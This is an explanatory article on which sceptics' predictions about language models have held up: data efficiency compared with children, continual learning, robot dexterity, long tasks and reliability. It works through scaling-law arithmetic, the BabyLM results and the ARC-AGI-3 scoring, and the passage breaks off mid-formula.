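# Critics' claims about language models that have largely held up

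## What did the critics say language models would be unable to do?

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since well before those products existed, a number of scientists and writers have argued that such networks would run into limits. Some of their predictions were wrong, especially those about mathematics and reasoning. Five have held up better: that these systems need far more data than people do, that they do not learn from their work once in use, that they handle objects poorly when they control robots, that they break down on long real-world jobs, and that they are unevenly reliable.

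Several of the original claims were about other machines, such as image classifiers and self-driving cars, so they need some restating before they can be tested on the language models of December 2026. Restating them requires a rough understanding of how a language model is made and what happens to it afterwards.

### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random and training adjusts them, so whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights.

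The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three quarters of an English word each. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and moves on to the following one. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that models are usually trained on about ten trillion tokens, which he estimated would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. To write, the finished model draws one token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

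After pretraining, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They show it good answers by experts, or they adjust its weights to favour outputs that people rate highly. LeCun and James Manyika (2026) note in *Learning Abstractions* that programs and mathematical proofs allow a cheaper method because a computer can check them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, and it may be a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human judge.

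A model's weights stay fixed after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job changes nothing in them. During a conversation, the model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. By early 2026, several models had windows of one or two million tokens. After the conversation, that text is gone unless something outside the model saves it, so a chatbot that seems to remember its user is reading notes from a separate database. Within the window, a model can get better at a task from examples or instructions, with no change to the weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Continual learning would be lasting improvement from experience gathered in use, without the loss of earlier abilities. That loss is a danger because training a network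 on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take many actions in sequence towards a goal. It might open a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions.

### The five claims

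The complaint about data is the oldest of the five. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, listed ten problems with multi-layered neural networks in *Deep Learning* (2018). The first was that deep learning "thus far is data hungry". He illustrated it with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears that definition can say at once whether they have one. Neural networks at the time could not learn a concept from a definition, and they worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

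A year later, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence on the same complaint. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone proves little, because engineers can produce as much of it as they want with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used general abilities to learn it, but a chess program may have no abilities beyond chess. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience.

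*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest in a series of tests that began with Chollet's paper, measures this by counting the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment and comparing that number with how many people need. Language models have improved a lot on the test. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs it, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%. But the count leaves out the data used to train the model beforehand, which Chollet's 2019 definition also takes into account.

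In *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), Meta AI reported LeCun as saying that a teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours, whereas the best self-driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of practice runs in simulation, and still drove less reliably than a person. The figures are illustrative, and in an earlier interview, O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, the learner takes 15 hours and the machine drives off cliffs 10,000 times. By 2024 LeCun had applied the comparison to language models, saying in an interview with Lex Fridman that they could pass the bar exam but "can't learn to drive in 20 hours like any 17-year old", or load a dishwasher like a ten-year-old who has seen it done once. This example combines a claim about how much data models need with a claim about physical skill, and the two need separate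 tests.

The claim that models do not learn from their work is more recent, and it was about language models from the start. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, made it in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*): "The large language models are learning from training data. It's not learning from experience." Sutton used "experience" to mean acting, seeing what follows and adjusting. In pretraining, a language model is trained on examples of what people did in various situations. Once in use, it gets no signal of what the right response would have been, and it does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that models do adjust, since a model working on a mathematics problem will often drop a failing approach and try another. That adjustment happens inside the context window, and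 Sutton did not accept it as learning about the world. Much of the later argument over memory and agents is about whether it counts as learning.

Patel's own complaint, that AI systems lack continual learning, is more practical. The podcaster called this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, as Transformer recounts, and Patel (2025) returned to it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* with a story from a dinner. A biologist there described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the reply missed that employees are useful because they can learn things like how one laboratory prepares its slides from a few remarks by a colleague, while no one wants to build a training pipeline for each such small task. Patel saw no robust and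 efficient way for AI systems to learn like this, and guessed that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

The leading sceptic on robots is Rodney Brooks, who has built them for decades at MIT and in several companies. In September 2025 the firms Figure and Tesla were training humanoid robots on video of people using their hands. Brooks answered in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that video leaves out touch and force, on which human hands depend, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicted that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He allows that dexterity may improve markedly in the meantime, so whether the prediction holds will depend largely on what counts as "pathetic". Patel argues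 that existing hardware is good enough, since people quickly learn to do useful work with it by remote control, and that the robots lack the ability to learn.

The claim about long jobs has no single source, but the best-known argument for it is LeCun's. If each token has a chance of at least p of being wrong, independently of the others, then the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer grows. With one error per thousand tokens, a ten-thousand-token answer would be free of errors less than once in 20,000 tries. The software company Lokad sets out the argument on its blog but rejects it because it would apply only if there were a single correct answer. In December 2025, Patel made a different argument, that a day's work contains a hundred small things that call for judgement and local knowledge, and that these differ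 from one day to the next, so no fixed set of trained skills will cover even one job. Marcus, looking back on 2025 in a newsletter, wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable".

The ninth problem on Marcus's 2018 list was unreliability. He wrote that deep learning works well as an approximation, but "its answers often cannot be fully trusted". The evidence at the time came from small changes to the input. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had inserted a distracting sentence into passages that sixteen question-answering systems had to read, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that developers train chatbots for the common questions, but the rare ones are endless, and on some of those "the system that appeared amazingly smart suddenly looks totally stupid". Brooks adds that a model produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not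 it is true. He says he asked ChatGPT for help with a compiler and got detailed instructions for library functions that did not exist.

Some of the critics have a financial or professional stake in being right. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked why it builds them when humanoids are coming. LeCun chairs a company named after his preferred kind of AI, and Sutton has co-founded one to build agents that learn from their own experience. People on the other side have the same kinds of stake, on a larger scale.

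### What the same critics got wrong

These five claims were picked in hindsight because they held up, so they are little evidence of how good the critics' overall record is. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that commonsense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, "essentially lie outside the scope" of the technique. Current models answer such questions easily. In March 2024 LeCun said of language models that "they can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". By September 2025 Patel could point to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have gone much further since. Sutton's reply was that a system can have a definite goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof. Marcus counts sixteen of seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, but several were only that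 something would not happen within the year, which is a much safer claim than that a method cannot do it. People also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much from models. Patel admits that anyone shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020 could have convinced him that half of all knowledge work was about to disappear.

### Turning the claims into tests

Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's paper include "thus far". They describe the networks of 2018, so a better network could make them false without showing that Marcus had been mistaken. The paper also concludes that artificial general intelligence will need other kinds of solution, which is a claim about what the method can ever do. LeCun made this kind of claim more bluntly in a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, saying that human-level AI will not come from just scaling up language models: "This is just not going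 to happen." Sutton also objects to the method, not to neural networks as such. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

One good counterexample refutes a claim that models cannot do something now. A claim that they never will is harder to assess, because no number of failures can prove it and the methods called language models keep changing. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which LeCun no longer considers pure language models. If the term is used that way, a critic can credit any success to whatever engineers added. The definition at the start of this section treats later training and tools as part of how a model is made and used, so successes that depend on them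 count against the critics.

Forecasts with dates fall in between. Brooks's runs to 2036, and Patel's to between 2030 and 2035. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, took the opposite side with a much nearer deadline. Transformer reports that he predicted "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026.

The table gives each claim in the present tense, with a result that would refute it.

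| Subject | The claim about today's systems | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A model needs far more training data than a person to reach the same level of skill. | A model reaches an adult's command of language after training on about as much of it as an adult has met. |
| Learning from work | A deployed model does not get lastingly better at a job by doing it. | After weeks in one workplace, an agent handles new tasks there clearly better than a fresh copy does, keeps its old abilities, and has had no retraining by its developer. |
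| Robots | Robots that run on learned models handle unfamiliar objects much worse than people do. | A robot does a wide range of manual tasks in places it has never been, at about human speed and success, with no remote operator. |
| Long jobs | Agents fail at most whole jobs that a professional would finish. | On a broad sample of real paid projects, judges find an agent's work at least as good as a professional's most of the time. |
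| Reliability | A model that can do a hard task will sometimes fail at it, or at an easier one. | A model gets a task right on every repetition and rewording, and rarely fails at anything easier. |

Two of these rows depend on a choice of definition. "Data" could mean every signal that reaches a learner, which would change the comparison considerably, since LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as many bytes through the eyes as a language model gets from text. The row on learning from work requires only improvement, wherever it is stored, so notes in a file would count. That standard fits Patel's complaint better than Sutton's.

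The verdicts rest on evidence up to December 2026. A claim *holds* if it still describes the best systems tested and successive results show no steady movement towards refuting it. It *holds in a narrower form* if the original wording has become false but a version restricted to certain tasks, conditions or measures is true and looks stable. Marcus's schmister example belongs in this category because a current model can use the word correctly after reading one definition in its context window, so any remaining complaint has to be about training. A claim is *giving way* if it remains true of most systems or most tasks but each new round of results comes closer to refuting it.

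## How much more data do language models need than people?

Researchers usually estimate this by dividing the number of tokens in a model's training data by the number of words a person has heard or read by adulthood. The ratio ranges from tens of thousands to a few million, depending on the model and the person. But it reflects only how much text developers used, and a model might have needed less. So researchers have also trained models on about as many words as a child hears, and taught people and models the same set of facts.

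### Counting the words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 210 million words over 18 years, and Patel puts the total at about 200 million tokens. Patel estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would get 50,000 times as much data as a person, and one trained on 100 trillion would get 500,000 times as much. Patel describes the difference as close to a million-fold, which would take a training set of 200 trillion tokens.

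These ratios treat a word as one token. Counting a token as three quarters of a word would lower them by a quarter, which matters much less than which person is used for the comparison. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated a range for people. He took a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the talk around a child, or 60 million words by the age of five and about 200 million by 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. In homes with little talk, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by the age of 20 without any reading.

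The table divides Patel's range for frontier models by each of these figures.

| Person | Words by adulthood | Ratio for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's keen reader | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Patel's average person | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Frank's lower bound | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |

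In 2023 Frank estimated that language models needed 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data as people, and at least 1,000 times as much as the best-read adults. The models of the time were OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on 500 billion tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on about a trillion, and a third whose leaked total was 3.6 trillion. Patel's range for 2026 is roughly 3 to 30 times that leaked total, so the gap has grown.

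Press coverage often converts the ratio into years. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* reports that a person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At Frank's upper rate, a person would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time, which is consistent with the size of a 2023 training set. Hearing 100 trillion tokens would take about six million years. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) still reported that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than models.

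The count omits what people inherit from evolution or take in through their senses, which critics of the comparison consider important. It also omits the text that models generate during reinforcement learning. Patel notes that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may produce hundreds or thousands of attempts at it.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

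The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition, tests how much a model can learn from a human amount of language. Entrants to its main track train a model on at most 100 million words, about what a child has heard by age eight at Frank's upper rate. A smaller track allows 10 million. The data include speech addressed to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simplified encyclopedia articles. In 2025 the organisers also limited training to about ten passes through the data, since no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

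The results were mixed. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested grammar with pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some entries scored close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (weights), which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. Learning most of English grammar, then, does not seem to require an enormous amount of text.

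The models did less well on tests of understanding. Every entry scored below both people and the Llama model on a set of tasks that included answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing would score 50%, the models scored at most a few points higher. One paper that won an award from the organisers tested whether small models can detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary expectations of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

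The small models also failed to learn in context. The organisers had hoped to test them by prompting alone, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that robust in-context learning does not emerge from so little data, and they kept the extra training for each task. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that support this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times what Patel's average person encounters by adulthood. Frank had pointed out in 2023 that a child who has encountered far less language than that can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

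The results showed little sign of rapid progress. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winning method, GPT-BERT, which the organisers retrained under the new limits. Its best version averaged 43.5 over all the tests, while the best new entry averaged 39.0. New entries did come out ahead in the 10-million-word track, by 42.3 to 37.4. The fourth round of BabyLM, at the EMNLP conference in 2026, kept both word limits and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

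A result from November 2026 is more favourable to machines. In *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, an article on the Russian science site N + 1, Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) describes a neural network trained on a thousand days of recordings of the language around infants. Its vocabulary grew at the same pace as children's. But a thousand days is less than three years, and a toddler knows far less language than an adult.

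### Teaching people and models the same facts

BabyLM models are trained from scratch, whereas adults and pretrained models have already learned a great deal when they take on something new. Simon Han and James McClelland at Stanford compared these two in 2025, using a task small enough to give to both.

In Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, people and language models had to learn an invented ranking of Albert Einstein, Elvis Presley and three US presidents by their skill at chess. They saw only eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "X is better than Y", and were told after each answer whether it was right. The 72 human participants went through the statements 20 times. Three models released in 2023 and 2024, DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, went through them 75 times in fine-tuning, a short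 round of further training that changes a model's behaviour by adjusting a relatively small number of weights.

People needed ten repetitions on average to get more than 90% of the statements right, and the fine-tuned models needed 35. This factor of 3.5 is far smaller than 50,000, so a pretrained model learning a handful of simple facts is not thousands of times less efficient than a person. The exact factor means little, though, because it depends on settings the experimenters chose, including how far each training step moves the weights.

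People and models differed more afterwards, when they judged 40 statements covering every possible pair. Some statements reversed a learned one, and others combined several. People averaged 90% when the ranking had Einstein above Presley, as most would expect, and 86% when it did not. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%. They still got every learned statement right, but they did no better than chance on reversed ones, such as judging whether Y is worse than X after learning that X is better than Y.

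A learner can need more data if a fact it learns in one direction is unavailable in the other, because the training text then has to contain both versions. A person who learns one version can infer the other.

The test scores somewhat overstate how well people did compared with the models, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the original statements well enough, while no model run failed that standard. The models are also more than two years old, and the experiment involves only eight sentences. Patel thinks the gap remains large for whole skills even after pretraining, citing how much expert-written material developers pay for to teach each one.

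The same models did much better when they learned the statements in context. They passed 90% within two repetitions, faster than people. They handled the new statements better than the fine-tuned versions did, though not as well as people. More than half of the participants who passed said they had worked out the full ranking for themselves during learning. When the researchers put a finished ranking in the context window, Llama 3.1 70B answered almost perfectly. Whether learning in context should count in a comparison with people is disputed, but it does not reduce the amount of data needed for pretraining, which has to come first.

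### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models may need more data than people because they are too small.

A formula from 2022 gives a way to estimate how much size could help. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

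L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. Because the terms are added, making the model bigger doesn't reduce the third term, and even an infinitely large model would have a loss of E + B/D^β. So unlimited model size can reduce the amount of data needed, but only to a minimum that can be calculated in four steps.

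1. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed cost, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in N would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in D. That happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. At this "compute-optimal" point, the parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. Now let N become infinite, so that the parameter term disappears. A smaller dataset D′ gives the same loss as before if B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
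4. Rearranging gives the saving in data: D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-estimated the exponents as about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the saving to about 7. Patel, who makes this argument, rounds the saving to 10. A model with 100 trillion parameters instead of 5 trillion would get only part of the saving, needing about 4.5 times less data with the original constants. A saving of 8.5 would reduce the ratio of 50,000 to about 6,000 and the ratio of 500,000 to about 59,000.

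The calculation assumes that the model was compute-optimal, and many are not. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the law's recommended 20 or so tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000. Such a model has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data of a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute. The parameter term is then a much larger part of its loss, and unlimited size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 200. That is a considerable correction to Patel's argument for small models, though it would still leave a gap of at least 250 times. The correction may not apply to the largest models. If Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters is right, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens is exactly at the recommended ratio.

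Another assumption is that the equation still holds for models far larger than those Hoffmann's group trained. The equation also describes training that uses each piece of text about once. When training makes many passes through a small, fixed amount of text, a larger model can do worse. Kim's group found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text less well than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the training of each. The larger model had overfitted, meaning it had learned the details of its training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text.

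Finally, the constants apply to one way of training, and a different method could have different ones. Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve. The calculation supports the narrower conclusion that, with the methods Hoffmann's group used, size alone will not close the gap. Experiments would have to determine how much of the gap better methods could close.

### Getting more out of the same text

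Until recently, developers had little reason to look for such methods because they could collect more text. But Kim's group cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Several groups have therefore asked how good a model can get if the data are fixed and computing power is unlimited.

The simplest approach is to reuse the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites 2023 findings that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, and that the gains fall off quickly after that.

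Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person. Their baseline, the best model they could get by adjusting its size and the number of passes over the data, reached a loss of 3.75. They then increased weight decay, a standard setting that discourages overfitting by pulling all the weights towards zero during training. The best value was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, the loss always fell as models got larger, approaching a limit of 3.43. The baseline would have needed 2.29 times as much data to match that limit.

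The researchers next used an ensemble, training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. This helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. They estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17 and a data saving of 5.17 times. With five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, they measured a saving of 3.75 times. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

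The same paper reports that in mathematics, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion, a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But all of those models started from a Llama model that had already been pretrained, so the figure applies only to the additional mathematics data.

In June 2026, Mandal, Berman and colleagues from the company Q Labs and Princeton University took a similar idea further in *q0*, using 100 million tokens and a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps so that a single run settled on one solution after another, and they saved a copy of the model each time. After a warm-up, each new copy learned from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that contributed most on text held back from training.

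After a total of 960 passes through the data, the combined model did as well as a standard one trained on about 12.9 times as much text. On three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, a standard model needed an average of 16 times as much text to match it. These figures are not directly comparable with Kim's much lower ones, because the two groups measured against different baselines. On the Q Labs scale, a plain ensemble of eight models already matched a standard model trained on about 10 times as much text, so the new techniques raised that figure by less than a third.

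The models are also still weak. The best version of Mandal and colleagues' system got 49% right on one of the tests, a set of multiple-choice science questions from grade-school exams.

The table shows how much of Patel's gap would remain if each saving applied in full to a frontier model.

| Source of the saving | Data needed falls by | Gap left from 50,000 | Gap left from 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
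| Kim and colleagues, five models (measured) | 3.75 times | 13,000 | 133,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, unlimited models (extrapolated) | 5.17 times | 9,700 | 97,000 |
| Infinite parameters, original Chinchilla constants (calculated) | 8.5 times | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| Mandal and colleagues (measured) | 12.9 times | 3,900 | 39,000 |

At best, these methods reduce the gap by about one order of magnitude out of roughly five. Their savings overlap because both experiments use models that are very large for the amount of text, so multiplying the savings together would exaggerate the total. The savings also may not carry over to frontier models. Kim's group found similar savings at every size they tried, and their fitted curves suggest this would continue, but their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, about a six-thousandth of the low end of Patel's range.

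## Is the comparison with human learning fair?

The ratios in the previous section compare a network that starts with random weights to a person who starts with a human brain, and they count only words. Defenders of language models say this is unfair because evolution shaped the brain in advance, the senses supply far more than language, and people replay their experiences in memory. Defenders also say that an adult learning something new should be compared with a model that has finished pretraining and is learning from its context window.

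### Did evolution do our pretraining?

On this view, pretraining is the model's equivalent of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so its trillions of tokens should not count against it. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an openly anti-hype page on Wellesley College's computer science site, replies that the genome has no room for trained weights. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so at two bits per pair it holds roughly 700 megabytes. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small language model, takes up about 12 gigabytes. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and anything it contains about language has to suit every language, because genes do not vary with the language a person speaks.

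The brain has 100 trillion synapses. The genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 of them, so it cannot set the strength of each connection the way training sets each weight in a language model.

It could still encode strong priors, assumptions a learner has before seeing any data, which let it draw conclusions from a few examples. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested in an interview with Patel that the important ones may be innate rewards, such as hunger, pain, social signals and curiosity, which steer what a person learns from. Results from game-playing programs give this some support. DeepMind's Agent57, which was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, including some in which earlier programs had hardly scored at all, though it played far longer than any person would.

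An experiment with language models shows that a useful prior can be compact. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 160 million tokens of abstract patterns before giving it any text. The patterns were grids whose cells changed according to a hidden rule. Each sequence had a different rule, so the network could predict the next token only by working out the rule. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from random weights. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as much web text. Short programs that contain no language can evidently prepare a network to learn it, although a gain of 1.6 times is very small compared with a gap of 50,000 times.

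Patel has a different reply, which does not depend on the size of the genome. If pretraining only gives a model what evolution gave humans, the model should then need little further training to learn new skills. Patel argues that a pretrained model still needs the equivalent of a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person does not. Nobody has measured the gap that remains after pretraining well, and Han and McClelland's much smaller factor of 3.5 comes from one small experiment.

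### What the senses add

LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data as a language model assumes that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits a second, which is probably too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 10 per fibre. At that rate, and allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes. The largest training sets that developers of open models have reported contain forty trillion tokens of text, which take up about 80 terabytes.

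Whether a child or the model looks more efficient depends on the unit used to measure the data. The child gets about four times as much data as the model in bytes, but 400,000 times less in words, assuming 100 million words by the age of 12.

People blind from birth miss most of the sensory data a sighted child receives, yet they grow up about as capable as sighted people except where sight is directly relevant. The same is broadly true of deafblind people, who may learn language through touch. There is no sign that blind children need far more words than sighted children, as they should if visual data were the reason children can learn from so few words.

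This makes the volume of sensory data a poor explanation, but it does not show that the senses are unimportant. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens as a result, none of which a network trained only on text can do. Frontier models now train on images as well as text, so a full comparison would have to count those images too.

### Replay and rehearsal

People also learn from the same experience more than once. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, replays patterns of activity from recent events, and people imagine what might have happened if they had acted differently.

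Machines that do something similar can learn from very little contact with the world. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, builds an internal model of each game, tries out moves inside it and re-analyses its past play as the model improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, and it beat people on 15 of the games. But on Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time to find rare rewards, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. Developers instead train language models mostly on text and on real attempts at tasks, without a separate model of the world to practise in.

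Whether rehearsal should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to measure how much data a learner needs from the world, rehearsal doesn't count, and a system like EfficientZero V2 is about as efficient as a person at many simple games. Someone interested in the learning process itself would want to count rehearsal for both people and machines. DeepMind's AlphaZero had the rules of chess built in and needed no examples of human play, but it played about 40 million games against itself to become good.

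Counting rehearsal does not change the ratios for language much. If a person went over every word a hundred times, Patel's 200 million words would become 20 billion, still 500 times fewer than 10 trillion tokens. The person would have to rehearse each word 50,000 times to close the gap. People also take in little that is new while they replay old experience.

### How much of the difference comes from priors

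These objections support a broader argument that sample efficiency depends mostly on what a learner already knows and only a little on its learning algorithm. The largest ratios compare a randomly initialized network with a person who has years of knowledge about objects, causes and other people. LeCun's 17-year-old, who learns to drive in 20 hours, already knows how things move, what a pedestrian is likely to do and what a road is for. A language model can look just as quick once it has good representations of its own. It can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. According to this argument, the rest of the gap comes from known causes, such as small models and the lack of an internal simulator to practise in, which researchers can address without a wholly new kind of learning.

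The best evidence that priors matter comes from a study that stopped people from using them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed a simple platform game without changing its logic. Some versions replaced meaningful pictures with plain blocks or added distracting objects. Others hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made things with the same function look different, or rotated the whole game 90 degrees. Several of these changes slowed people considerably. When the researchers masked the main cues about objects together, the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players moved almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising what worked.

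The researchers also used a smaller version of the game to test a program that learned by seeking out new situations. Hiding what objects were or what they were for made little difference to the program, because it had never used that information. But it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built a program with human-like assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people. But the program was not a neural network, so its success does not show that a network with the same assumptions would learn that fast.

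Both studies show that much of the human advantage at games comes from prior knowledge, but they leave open where that knowledge came from. If people are born with it, the argument goes back to the genome. If they learn it in their first few years, then the way children learn can extract it from a few years' data, which is the ability critics say machines lack.

Driving would be a good test, because developers could first give a machine the equivalent of a childhood, perhaps 18 simulated years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then 30 hours of driving lessons. No existing system can learn to drive well this way. Defenders of the priors argument answer that such a system would be too large for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 1,100 on the eight-chip machines that typically run frontier language models, and small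 models need more data. This reasonably explains why self-driving companies need so many miles, but the claim that better priors would be enough remains a guess until someone tries the experiment.

### Learning an unfamiliar game in context

A test of in-context learning avoids some of these difficulties. The adult and the pretrained model can both use what they already know, and researchers measure how much experience each needs to learn something new. ARC-AGI-3 was built for this purpose. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from before ARC-AGI-3's launch, equates the number of actions a player needs with learning efficiency.

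The test consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between moves, so reflexes do not matter. Players get no instructions and have to discover even the goal themselves. The designers allowed only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that act with intent. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Twenty-five games are public, and 110 are private to make it harder for developers to prepare for them.

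About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, ten to a game, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize used their results to set a baseline. For each level, the baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If a model takes a actions, its score for the level is:

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

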